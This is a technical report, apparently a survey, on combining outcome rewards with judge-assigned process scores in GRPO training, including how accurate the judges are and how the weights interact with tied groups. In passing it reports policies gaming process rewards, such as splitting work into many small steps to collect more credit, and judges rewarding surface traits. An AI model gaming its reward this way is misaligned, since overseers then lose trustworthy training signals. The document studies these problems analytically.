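In one of their examples, the agent guesses the size of an explosion from search snippets. The critique points out that it never opened the encyclopedia page named in the question, and the second attempt opens the page and gets the answer. In the other, four painters each work 3/8 of a day for three weeks, and the question asks for the hours each one worked. The agent wrongly divides each painter's 189 hours by four. The critique mentions a missing print command in the agent's code but not the division error, yet the second attempt is correct.

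### How often scorers miss an error

ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematics solutions with human labels, is the usual test of a step scorer. The scorer has to find the first wrong step or declare the solution correct. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a scorer that approves everything gets 0. The table gives average F1 scores across the benchmark's four parts, as reported by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues.

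| Scorer | Type | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | Classifier, Monte Carlo labels | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Classifier, human labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted judge | 61.2 |
| GenPRM-7B | Trained reasoning judge | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | Trained reasoning judge | 75.8 |
| o1-mini | Prompted reasoning model | 87.9 |

Reasoning before grading clearly helps, although the scorers also differ in their base models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, beats GPRM-14B, a specialized judge from November 2026, by 12 points. But GPRM-14B leads by 74.6 to 68.8 on PRMBench, where a language model inserted errors into correct solutions.

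The weaker scorers err mostly by marking faulty steps as correct. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct recognizes 90.9% of the correct solutions but locates the first error in only 36.6% of the faulty ones.

The gap is wider on harder proofs. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large classifier, scores 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*. Pandit and colleagues also tested three models that appear in the methods above. They report the mean and harmonic mean of two rates for single steps, and the rates in the table are calculated from those.

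| Model | Role | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | F1 for first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Best model tested | 94% | 79% | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Wrote Agent-RRM's training judgments | 95% | 62% | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Atom-Searcher's judge | 96% | 46% | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Agent-RRM before training | 93% | 38% | 34.3 |

All four accept nearly every correct step but differ in how many wrong ones they catch. A step that depends on an earlier mistake counts as wrong even if it follows logically, so some of the missed errors may be valid deductions from a false premise.

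A judge model scores steps more accurately when it reasons more. Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its F1 for single steps from 61.5 to 74.6. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over many quick judgments brought almost no improvement.

Pooling judgments more strictly finds more errors but also raises more false alarms. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) flag a step if any of eight runs rejects it. With GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, this catches about 90% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify*. If each run independently flagged 3% of correct steps, however, eight runs would flag 22%. Their method also rewrites a proof as short modules with stated premises and checks each module separately. This reduced false alarms on the olympiad problems, and on 100 research papers with known errors, it found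 more of the errors than reading the whole proof did.

### Beyond mathematics

Agent-RRM and Atom-Searcher's judge grade web research, which has its own kinds of errors, such as misreading a page, repeating a failed search or accepting a claim without checking it. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 agent rollouts as helpful, neutral or harmful. Two annotators working independently agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

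The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps and correctly located the first error, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of rollouts. A reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model family of Atom-Searcher's judge, scored 68.5% and 52.0% on these two measures. It labelled 70.0% of steps correctly on HotpotQA, one of Atom-Searcher's training sources, but only 53.1% on the harder GAIA tasks.

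The models tended to rate steps as "helpful" and had the most difficulty with neutral steps. A search that finds nothing may still rule out a possibility, and its value often becomes clear only later. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues found the same difficulty in mathematics. Their judge put the first error in the wrong place in 37.6% of cases when it couldn't see the later steps. Showing it those steps reduced the figure to 15.7%, largely because it stopped mistaking useful detours for errors.

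Imperfect step grades can still add information. Fan, Chen and colleagues had judges choose among eight attempts at each GAIA task. When the Qwen judge relied on its verdict on the final result, 35.9% of its choices were correct. Adding its step labels raised this to 50.9%, but a majority vote of the answers reached 49.1%, and a perfect selector would have reached 77.4%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models, especially classifiers, lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. But some skill transfers. GPRM-14B, trained only on mathematics, located the first error in 54.0% of a set of failed agent rollouts, compared with 28.0% for GPT-4.1 with a direct prompt.

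Training on relevant data seems to help more. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a scorer can tell a correct tool call from a plausible wrong one, and scorers specialized for tool use do better on it. Fan, Chen and colleagues trained a judge on 800 of their labelled rollouts and raised its step accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. An untrained judge like Atom-Searcher's could probably improve a good deal with a modest number of human labels.

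### Calibrated scores

Park and colleagues attribute part of the overconfidence of process reward models to scoring partial solutions without accounting for which policy will finish them. A score that is accurate for a strong policy is too high for a weak one. Training the reward models further on the target policy's success rates removed most of this bias. The Qwen team's classifier was poorly calibrated before this training but the best calibrated of the three tested afterward, so poor initial calibration need not rule a reward model out.

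*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) estimates a distribution of possible success rates from the scorer's internal state, rather than a single probability. A cautious user can then use a value from the low end of the distribution instead of the middle. The method substantially improved calibration for scorers that already ranked solutions reliably.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) subtracts a penalty for uncertainty:

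adjusted score = μ − 0.5 × √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1))

Here μ is the estimated chance that the step is correct, and κ, which the scorer also learns, is high when that estimate is reliable. A step with μ = 0.8 scores 0.78 if κ is 99 but 0.70 if κ is 3. In GRPO, this could give a step with a high but unreliable estimate a smaller reward than a step whose high estimate is reliable.

None of these methods applies directly to a grade for a functional unit, because a grade such as 3 out of 5 for reflection doesn't predict an event whose frequency can be checked. The scale would need a testable meaning, such as the probability that a verification passage would have rejected a wrong answer. Researchers could then plant wrong answers and count how many the passage rejects.

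### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Accuracy on labelled steps can also overstate how good a judge is, because a judge can reach the right verdict for irrelevant reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare the reasons that models give for preferring one response over another with the reasons of human experts. They split each expert's explanation into separate points, have the model list its own reasons, and match the two lists one to one. Rationale consistency is the share of the expert's points that have a match in the model's list.

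In one example, a user wants advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts prefer response B, mainly because response A leaves out the name and exceeds the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both choose B, but o3 finds three of the experts' four points and o3-mini finds none. Instead, o3-mini praises B's emoji and its heading, which gives the length as fewer than 100 characters, but doesn't check whether that is true.

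The two models have similar accuracy across the whole test, but o3-mini's rationale consistency is almost 50% lower. Even the best of the 19 models score only about 0.4 on rationale consistency. This score can understate how sound a model's judgment is, since a model may give a good reason that the expert did not write down.

Wang, Liu and colleagues call this pattern deceptive alignment. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later, and these experiments show no evidence of such an aim.

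Training a judge only on its verdicts makes the problem worse, because rationale consistency falls during training. One way to counter this is to multiply the reward for a correct verdict by a score for the judge's reasons, which is higher when the reasons that match the expert's points come first. If an expert gave four points and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. Judges trained this way ended with a consistency of 37%, compared with 25% for training on verdicts alone, and their accuracy rose by 3 and 7 points on two benchmarks.

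For unit rewards, the basis for a judge's scores matters because the policy changes during training. A judge that has learned to score tidy headings higher can be accurate as long as careful rollouts also tend to have them. Once the policy learns to write tidy headings everywhere, they no longer help the judge separate good reasoning from bad.

### Units with no right answer

Some steps have a known correct value. *The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) turns programming problems into stories and runs the original programs to record their intermediate values. A policy that reasons through the story can earn rewards for reaching those values, without a learned scorer. No program can produce the correct risk note or web search plan, so the accuracy figures above are only weak evidence of how well a judge grades such units.

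The most common error is probably approving an empty unit, since judges readily accept wrong steps. In GRPO, this usually leaves credit uncorrected. If one rollout contains a real check and another an empty one, a judge with Qwen3-30B-A3B's error rates on *Hard2Verify* would rank the two correctly 44% of the time, score them the same 54% of the time and reverse them 2% of the time.

Reversals do more damage because they move credit in the wrong direction. They become common when the judge responds to traits that vary between rollouts but have little to do with quality, such as fluency or confidence. For example, the judge may grade a risk note with five generic dangers above one with only the danger that matters, or a reflection that presents everything as confirmed above one that honestly includes an unresolved doubt.

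Grades for plans are prone to a different error. A judge that sees the whole rollout may grade a plan by how the search turned out, giving a sensible plan a low grade because a page failed to load, or a careless plan a high grade because the first search happened to succeed. The auxiliary reward then repeats the outcome reward's mistake instead of correcting it.

Researchers could measure all of these errors without agreeing on an ideal plan or reflection. They could damage one unit of a rollout in a known way, such as by replacing a real check with a restatement, and count how often the judge rates the original higher. Pandit and colleagues caution that planted errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally, so the test would also need some natural failures labeled by humans.

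## Adding the two rewards within one training update

Even a judge that passed such tests would affect the policy only through the group-relative advantage. Depending on the group, computing this advantage can remove the score's effect or make the score determine the whole update, however small its weight.

### Conflicting updates on a shared step

Deng and colleagues argue that outcome rewards produce conflicting gradients, which is part of their reason for adding a unit score. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the conflict with two rollouts that start with the same two correct steps. One reaches the right answer, and the other makes a mistake at the third step. GRPO raises the probability of the shared steps because of the first rollout and lowers it because of the second.

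Such updates do conflict, but over many rollouts they still add up to the right direction. Suppose a step raises the chance of success from 10% to 30%, and half of the rollouts use it. The overall success rate is then 20%. Of the rollouts with the step, 30% succeed and land 0.8 above the mean, while 70% fail and land 0.2 below it:

average advantage before scaling = 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = +0.1

Rollouts without the step average −0.1. Training therefore makes the step more likely, even though most rollouts that contain it fail.

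Because of noise, an update can discourage a step that triples the chance of success. In a group of 16 rollouts, eight with the step and eight without, those with the step do better about 76% of the time, equally well 15% of the time and worse 8% of the time. The update discourages the step in that last 8% of groups. Updates from other groups eventually offset this, but that takes many rollouts.

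A good auxiliary score can reduce this noise. Suppose a judge approves 80% of the rollouts with the step and 20% of those without it. In the same group of 16, the gap in approval is about three standard errors, compared with one for the gap in success. A bad score adds bias instead. If the judge had the same preference for a step that achieved nothing, it would push the policy towards that step in nearly every group, and sampling more rollouts would not remove this bias.

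Some miscredit is systematic, however. Trusting a pattern from the first few cases is poor mathematics, but if it raises the chance of a right answer, its average advantage is positive. The outcome reward measures only whether the answer is right, so it reinforces the habit. An auxiliary score can discourage the habit only by changing the goal of training, which may reduce accuracy.

Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove a more exact version of the averaging argument in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. When several rollouts begin with the same tokens, those tokens have the same probabilities in each rollout, so their updates add up. The sum equals the update the tokens would get from a process reward model that scored the shared opening by the mean outcome of the rollouts that contain it. This score is the Monte Carlo label described earlier, computed from rollouts already sampled for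 training. The proof assumes one update per batch and a loss that weights all tokens equally.

In the group of four from the start of the report, suppose the successful rollout (+1.73) and one failure (−0.58) share an opening. The opening gets an average of +0.58 because one of its two continuations succeeded, while both rollouts without it failed.

The amount of credit this hidden scoring assigns depends on how much the rollouts overlap. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six rollouts and found shared openings in all but 12 of 6,700 groups, but two rollouts count as sharing an opening if they merely start with the same word. The proportion of tokens inside shared openings is more informative, and it rose sharply as validation accuracy levelled off. The estimates remain rough because an opening may have only two or three continuations, and two rollouts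 that phrase the same plan differently do not count as sharing it.

Sullivan and Koller also object that the update on an opening grows with the number of rollouts that share it. In their example, three rollouts share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The opening's mean of 0.33 is below the group's 0.42, so GRPO lowers the opening's probability, counting the shortfall once for each of the three rollouts, even though one of them was the best in the group. Dividing each token's update by the number of rollouts that share it raised average accuracy in three of four training settings, in one case from 53.9% to 57.4%. But the count also weights each path by how often the policy takes it, so dividing by it changes what training optimizes as well as how evenly it spreads credit.

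### When the auxiliary score reverses the order

Atom-Searcher's total reward is a weighted average of the unit score and the outcome. Suppose rollout A has the better outcome and rollout B the better score. B receives the higher total when

weight × (B's score − A's score) > (1 − weight) × (A's outcome − B's outcome)

The table shows the score gap this requires.

| Weight of the auxiliary score | Right answer against wrong | F1 of 0.8 against 0.5 |
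|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | More than 1 | More than 0.3 |
| 0.4 | More than 1.5 | More than 0.45 |
| 0.25 | More than 3 | More than 0.9 |
| 0.1 | More than 9 | More than 2.7 |

If scores run from 0 to 1, two answers' scores can differ by at most 1. When outcomes are simply right or wrong and the score's weight is at most 0.5, a wrong answer can never earn more total reward than a right one, though the two can tie at exactly 0.5. With F1 as the outcome reward, a worse answer can more easily come out ahead, because differences in F1 are often small. Atom-Searcher's scores run from −3 to 5, so without rescaling they can differ by as much as 8, and a wrong answer can earn more than a right one at any weight above 1/9.

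A reversal can be correct. In the aircraft-engine question, a judge that raises the answer "F100" above one with better word overlap may be correcting the outcome reward. A rule that prevents reversals also stops a good judge from ranking a near miss above a lucky guess.

The auxiliary score can turn a negative advantage into a positive one even when the order stays the same. In this group, the weight is 0.4.

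| Rollout | Outcome | Auxiliary score | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | +1.51 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.90 |

With the outcome reward alone, rollout 2 would get −0.58. Adding the score makes training reinforce this rollout even though its answer is wrong. That is the correction Deng and colleagues hoped for if the reasoning is sound up to a late slip, but if the judge has missed an early error, training reinforces flawed reasoning that looks sound.

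At the other extreme, a score can have no effect. If a judge gives every right answer in a group 0.9 and every wrong one 0.3, the totals are a stretched and shifted copy of the outcomes, and GRPO turns them back into the outcome-only advantages. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a case of this for models that answer questions about videos. Some earlier methods compare performance on a video with performance on a shuffled or reversed copy, and can give the same bonus C to every correct rollout in a group. Correct rollouts then receive 1 + C instead of 1, and the factor 1 + C cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A judge that infers the quality of the reasoning from the answer therefore adds almost nothing in a group with mixed outcomes.

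Tests of the plain weighted average have been discouraging. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on a mix of answer correctness and the average step score from a process reward model. All three had lower average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks than with outcome-only GRPO: 31.8% against 33.7%, 35.2% against 36.6%, and 39.8% against 42.9%. Fan and colleagues did gain from adding a score to the outcome reward, but the score came from a judge they had trained specifically for their task.

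### How a tied group cancels the weight

The weight itself disappears when every rollout in a group has the same outcome. The outcome term is then a constant, which drops out when GRPO subtracts the mean:

reward − mean = weight × (score − mean score)

standard deviation of the rewards = weight × standard deviation of the scores

advantage = (score − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

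Suppose four rollouts all fail and receive scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

| Score | Reward at weight 0.5 | Reward at weight 0.01 | Advantage at either weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.002 | −1.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.004 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.006 | +0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.008 | +1.34 |

The size of the score differences disappears too. Scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would produce the same four advantages, so differences that may be only judging noise affect the policy as strongly as large ones. The best-scored failure gets an advantage of +1.34, not far below the +1.73 that the only success in a group of four gets.

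In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (October 2026), Gwak and Ritter derive this cancellation for a reward whose auxiliary term looks safely small. They give rollouts that agree with the majority answer a reward of 1 and the others −1. The auxiliary term then changes the reward among agreeing rollouts by at most 0.05. The term can never rank a disagreeing rollout above an agreeing one, but when all rollouts agree, it produces advantages of the usual size.

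When the weight is exactly zero, or the judge gives every rollout the same score, all rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. As the weight shrinks, the score therefore keeps nearly its full effect until the weight is very close to zero, then loses it almost abruptly. The small constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation smooths this drop slightly. With a constant of 0.000001, as in Gwak and Ritter's experiments, the advantages in the table shrink by half only when the weight falls to about 0.0000045.

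Format penalties also break the tie. Suppose the fourth rollout has a broken format and earns −1, as in Atom-Searcher. At a weight of 0.5, the other three get +0.38, +0.57 and +0.76. At a weight of 0.01, they get +0.57, +0.58 and +0.58, so the scores hardly matter next to the penalty. With an outcome reward such as F1, exact ties are rarer but still occur.

Tied groups make up much of the training data when problems are hard. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) sampled eight solutions per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. All eight failed on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH training set and on 82.9% of those in a harder set, DAPO-MATH. After a full pass of GRPO training, the shares were still 39.9% and 78.2%, and a 7-billion-parameter model did only slightly better. If a judge's score were added to the reward on the harder set, that score alone would determine the update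 in roughly four out of five groups, whatever its weight.

This may be a benefit, since a model trained only on outcomes learns nothing from these groups. But it also means that researchers can't attribute a gain to the judge's accuracy without a suitable control. Gwak and Ritter trained a small model on 30 AIME problems, using two auxiliary scores computed from the model's own token probabilities. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 25.5% with majority agreement alone, 26.0% with random auxiliary scores, and 27.5% and 27.6% with the two real scores. The 95% confidence interval for the better score's lead over random scores just includes zero. In a larger model, the same score only matched training without an auxiliary reward, and the other score did worse.

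As a stricter control, they propose computing the auxiliary terms as usual and then shuffling them among the agreeing rollouts of each group. Each group keeps the same set of advantages, but the advantages no longer depend on which rollout reasoned better. Deng and colleagues could have tested Atom-Searcher this way by shuffling unit scores among rollouts with equal F1.

When every solution in a group is correct, the auxiliary score only separates correct solutions from each other, and those with better-looking reasoning may not make better training data. Gwak and Ritter had another model grade correct solutions for validity, completeness, consistency and relevance. Solutions selected by their first score, which measures the model's confidence, were graded higher than randomly chosen ones. Their second score favours solutions in which the model's uncertainty varies overall but changes smoothly,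 and for the smaller model, the solutions it selected were graded lower than random ones. Yet when they fine-tuned the smaller model on correct solutions weighted by each score, the second score led to higher average accuracy (29.5%) than the first score (28.1%) or equal weights (27.6%).

### Keeping the weight in force

One remedy is to normalize each reward separately before adding them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, do this with group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization:

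combined advantage = outcome weight × normalized outcome + auxiliary weight × normalized score

A final step rescales the combined advantages across the whole training batch. Before that step, the normalized outcomes in the tied group above are all zero, and the extreme scores contribute ±0.67 at an auxiliary weight of 0.5 but only ±0.013 at 0.01. The weight therefore again controls how much the auxiliary reward affects the update, as long as the batch also contains groups with mixed outcomes. If every group were tied, the rescaling would cancel the weight.

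Liu, Dong and colleagues developed GDPO to solve a related problem. When two rollouts are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO gives them the same advantages whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though a total of 2 means that a rollout passed both tests. GDPO makes the advantages twice as large in the second case. In a tool-calling task, replacing GRPO with GDPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. In mathematics with a length limit, a model of the same size scored 29.8% on AIME before training, 23.1% after training with GRPO and 29.4% after training with GDPO. Programs checked the format and length, so these results don't show how well GDPO works with a judge's noisier scores.

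Separate normalization also removes the protection against reversals. Suppose half of a group of 16 rollouts are correct, and the judge gives one wrong rollout 0.6 and all the others 0.5. After normalization, right and wrong answers are 2 units apart, but the judge's 0.1 difference becomes 4.1 units. The wrong rollout then ranks above the correct ones if the auxiliary reward has more than about a third of the total weight.

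When two rewards rise and fall together, their sum counts the shared part twice. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju, November 2026) corrects for this by transforming the normalized rewards so that they are uncorrelated before adding them. With three or four rewards, the method reached a higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs, by nearly 4%, but accuracy on held-out tasks did not improve. With two rewards, even its training reward was lower than GDPO's.

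Their analysis suggests that the method suits reasoning scores poorly. For two rewards with weights a and b, the method starts to penalize the one with the lower weight when

correlation > 2ab / (a² + b²)

With weights of 0.75 for the outcome and 0.25 for the reasoning score, the threshold is 0.6. If a judge's scores tracked correctness more closely than that, training would discourage good reasoning. Olaleye and colleagues saw this effect in mathematics, where a format reward that was almost a copy of the accuracy reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

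A simpler option is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In a tied group, the advantage is then weight × (score − mean score), which preserves the weight and the size of the score differences. At a weight of 0.5, the four failures above would get advantages of −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15, and at 0.01 these would be 50 times smaller.

Removing the division can leave the weaker reward with too little influence. When Liu, Dong and colleagues removed it in the tool-calling task, the share of correctly formatted outputs fell to 0%, although tool-call accuracy stayed close to GRPO's. One possible reason is that their correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, while their format reward ranged only from 0 to 1. When outputs in a group tie on correctness, GRPO's division amplifies their differences in format, and this amplification is lost without the division.

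### Letting the outcome decide when the score counts

Changing the weight may not make the model prioritize the outcome when the other reward is easier to earn. Liu, Dong and colleagues halved the weight of their length reward and saw almost no change in how often responses exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

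A reasoning score could likewise count only when the answer is right. A wrong answer could then never receive more reward than a right one, whatever the score's weight, and the policy would get no reward for fluent reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. But if every rollout in a group failed, all of them would still receive the same reward, and sound steps in failed rollouts would still get no credit.

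VeriGate does the opposite and uses process scores only when every rollout in a group fails. It applies ordinary GRPO to groups with mixed outcomes and makes no update when every rollout succeeds. When all rollouts fail, Agrawal and colleagues add each step's score to the scores of all later steps, then normalize these sums across the group, so steps in the same rollout can get different advantages. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the individual results. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

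| Training | When process scores replace the outcome | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Never | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO | Never | 26.6% |
| One process score per rollout | Always | 10.0% |
| One process score per rollout | When all rollouts fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate without its gate | Always | 21.7% |
| VeriGate without later steps in the sum | When all rollouts fail | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | When all rollouts fail | 27.8% |

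VeriGate's gate matters more than how it assigns credit to steps. With the gate, even one crude score per rollout comes within about a point of the full method. Agrawal and colleagues report an average improvement of about 20% over GRPO. This is an average of relative gains, and it comes largely from one benchmark, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. Average accuracy is 3.0 points higher than with GRPO and only 1.2 points higher than with Dr. GRPO, which uses no process scores. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO is 1.6 points.

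They also tried adding the outcome to every step score in every group, at several weights, and found no consistent improvement. Their method has two weaknesses. Because it normalizes within the group, process scores have their full effect in every group of failures, as in the tied groups above. Summing scores over later steps also favours longer responses. The first of ten mediocre steps, each scored 0.5, gets 5.0, while the first of five good steps, each scored 0.9, gets 4.5.

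Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use process scores in every group but limit how much wrong answers can gain from them. They subtract the average score of the wrong rollouts in a group from each wrong rollout's score, then add the result to the normalized outcome. Correct rollouts keep their full scores. In one of their examples, a well-written but wrong solution to a maximization problem scores 0.736. The wrong solutions average 0.643, so this one gets a bonus of only 0.093 before weighting.

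With eight rollouts per problem, this raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks from 30.7% with outcome rewards to 35.6%. Without the subtraction, the average was 32.2%. The subtraction changes the expected update, although the researchers argue that it reduces noise and leaves that update unchanged. Equal pushes towards all possible rollouts cancel out on average because probabilities sum to 1, but equal pushes towards only the wrong rollouts make wrong answers more likely. The subtraction removes such a push, which may be the main reason it helps.

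In verifiable prefix policy optimization (VPPO), Liu, Yu and colleagues use the process reward model only to find the first error in each wrong rollout. Tokens before the error get a reward of 0.5, tokens from the error onwards get 0, and all tokens in a correct rollout get 1. The method then subtracts the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation.

In the algebra problem from Lightman and colleagues, suppose one rollout succeeds, one has five correct lines before a wrong sixth, and two go wrong on the first line. If all lines are equally long, the group's average reward is (1 + 0.42 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.35. The five correct lines get +0.15 and the wrong one gets −0.35, whereas the outcome reward alone would give all six −0.25. VPPO thus directly corrects the penalty on correct lines, and it also works when every rollout fails.

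Failed rollouts often contain useful reasoning. Among 3,000 wrong solutions, 88% had at least one correct step, and the first error came on average about a third of the way through. On eight of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, the model failed all 32 attempts from the start but succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. Some of these successes may simply reflect extra sampling, since the model made 32 more attempts from each opening.

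For the three models on which the weighted average had done worse than GRPO, VPPO raised average accuracy on the eight benchmarks from 33.7% to 35.4%, from 36.6% to 38.0% and from 42.9% to 44.8%. Another method, which rewarded wrong rollouts by their share of correct steps but gave every token the same credit, reached 32.4%, 35.0% and 43.1%. This suggests that where the credit goes within a rollout matters, although VPPO also normalizes differently.

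In an early version, the policy learned to split its work into many small numbered steps, so that more text came before the first error. Liu, Yu and colleagues countered this by withholding the reward from the last stretch before the error. Their method rewards every correct step equally, whether or not it brings the solution closer. It also requires an error with a definite location, such as the point where a verification passage wrongly accepts x = 7. A plan or a risk note can be poor even when no statement in it is wrong.

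## Lowering the auxiliary weight as training proceeds

Scores for units such as plans and risk notes are always somewhat noisy, so Deng and colleagues give them less weight as training proceeds. They expect the scores to have much to correct early on, when sound reasoning often ends in a wrong answer, but too little later to justify the noise.

As the score's weight falls from 0.5 to 0, the outcome's weight rises, so the balance between them shifts faster than it would if only the score's weight changed.

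| Point in training | Weight of the score | Weight of the outcome | Score gap that offsets a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Halfway | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 19 |

The argument assumes that reasoning improves along with the answers, which isn't always true. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, tested this assumption on chess, where a program can compare each claim in the reasoning with a chess engine's analysis. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to analyse candidate moves in a fixed format, then trained it with outcome rewards. In the second stage, the share of correct moves rose from 21.2% to 53.4%, but the average error in the model's claimed win rates grew from 31 to 45 percentage points. The share of positions in which the model chose the move it had rated highest also fell, from 96.1% to 72.1%.

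A second version also received a reward for accurate claims, at a constant overall weight. It chose the correct move about as often (53.6%), with a win-rate error of 22 points and a consistency of 97.8%. Dropping the reasoning reward would matter little to someone who only wants good moves, but a lot to someone who wants to rely on the analysis. The chess engine is also far more accurate than a judge of plans and reflections, so keeping its reward adds little noise.

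### Groups with different outcomes

When the rollouts in a group have different outcomes, lowering the auxiliary weight limits how often the auxiliary score can outweigh that difference. If scores run from 0 to 1, an answer with an F1 of 0.5 can overtake one with 0.8 only in the first 54% of training. If Atom-Searcher uses its grades of −3 to 5 without rescaling, a wrong answer can overtake a right one during the first 78% of training.

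### Tied groups late in training

In a tied group the weight cancels, so lowering it has almost no effect until it is practically zero. How much this matters depends on how many groups are tied. With 16 rollouts per question, about 85% of groups are tied at a success rate of 1%, because every rollout fails, almost none at 50%, and about 85% at 99%, because every rollout succeeds. The outcome reward therefore becomes more informative as a question goes from nearly impossible to moderately hard, as Deng and colleagues argue, but less informative again once the policy almost always succeeds.

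In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to operate phone apps and found that the share of rollouts with an advantage within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% to 48% during training. They explain that the policy becomes more deterministic, so more groups succeed or fail as a whole. Ties don't always become more common, though. In the VeriGate experiments on mathematics, the share of problems on which every rollout failed fell slightly during training.

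A rough calculation shows that such growth could increase the judge's influence even as its weight decays. GRPO scales the advantages in every group to a variance of 1, so the judge's influence can be measured as its share of that variance. Suppose 14% of groups are tied at the start and 48% when the weight reaches 0.05. In the other groups, half the answers are right, and the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and no relation to correctness. The judge then accounts for 26% of the variance at the start and 48% at the later point, although its weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05. If the weight had stayed at 0.5, the later share would have been 55%, so decay removes only 7 percentage points. Atom-Searcher's F1 reward produces fewer exact ties than the phone agent's reward, so the effect there may be weaker.

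Tied groups caused serious problems for TIRESRAG-R1, a method that trains 3-billion-parameter models to answer questions by searching. In *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025) add three scores to the outcome reward. They removed questions from the training set that had only right or only wrong rollouts, which became common later in training. Without this filter, average F1 on four benchmarks fell from 49.6 to 22.8, below the 44.2 that plain GRPO reached, also without a filter.

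The unfiltered version did much worse than plain GRPO, which He et al. attribute to zero advantages and noisy updates. But once auxiliary scores enter the reward, they set the advantages in a tied group, so those advantages are usually not zero. This could explain the gap, although the experiment does not isolate this cause.

Judge scores might still be useful in groups where every answer is right. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models only on mathematics problems that the untrained model had solved in all eight attempts. The table gives average results over eight benchmarks.

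| Training on problems already solved | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| With a judge's score for reasoning quality | 30.0 | 38.2 |
| With a reward model's score | 29.6 | 40.2 |
| With three imaginary zero rewards per group | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| With two deliberately wrong solutions per group | 31.5 | 41.2 |

The judge's score improved the smaller model by 1.1 points and worsened the larger one by 0.5. The imaginary zeros give every correct rollout the same positive advantage and contain no information about the reasoning, yet they helped the smaller model more than the judge did. Deliberately wrong solutions worked best for both models. So when the policy has mastered a question, ranking its correct answers with a judge seems a poor way to make further progress. Leaving the score out of these groups would limit its influence far more directly than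 lowering its weight, which cancels out.

### Habits that outlast the reward

Removing a reward does not undo what the policy learned from it. GRPO changes a behavior only when rollouts with and without it receive different rewards. Under the outcome reward alone, a generic risk note that doesn't affect the answer has an average advantage of zero, so training does not push the policy to drop it.

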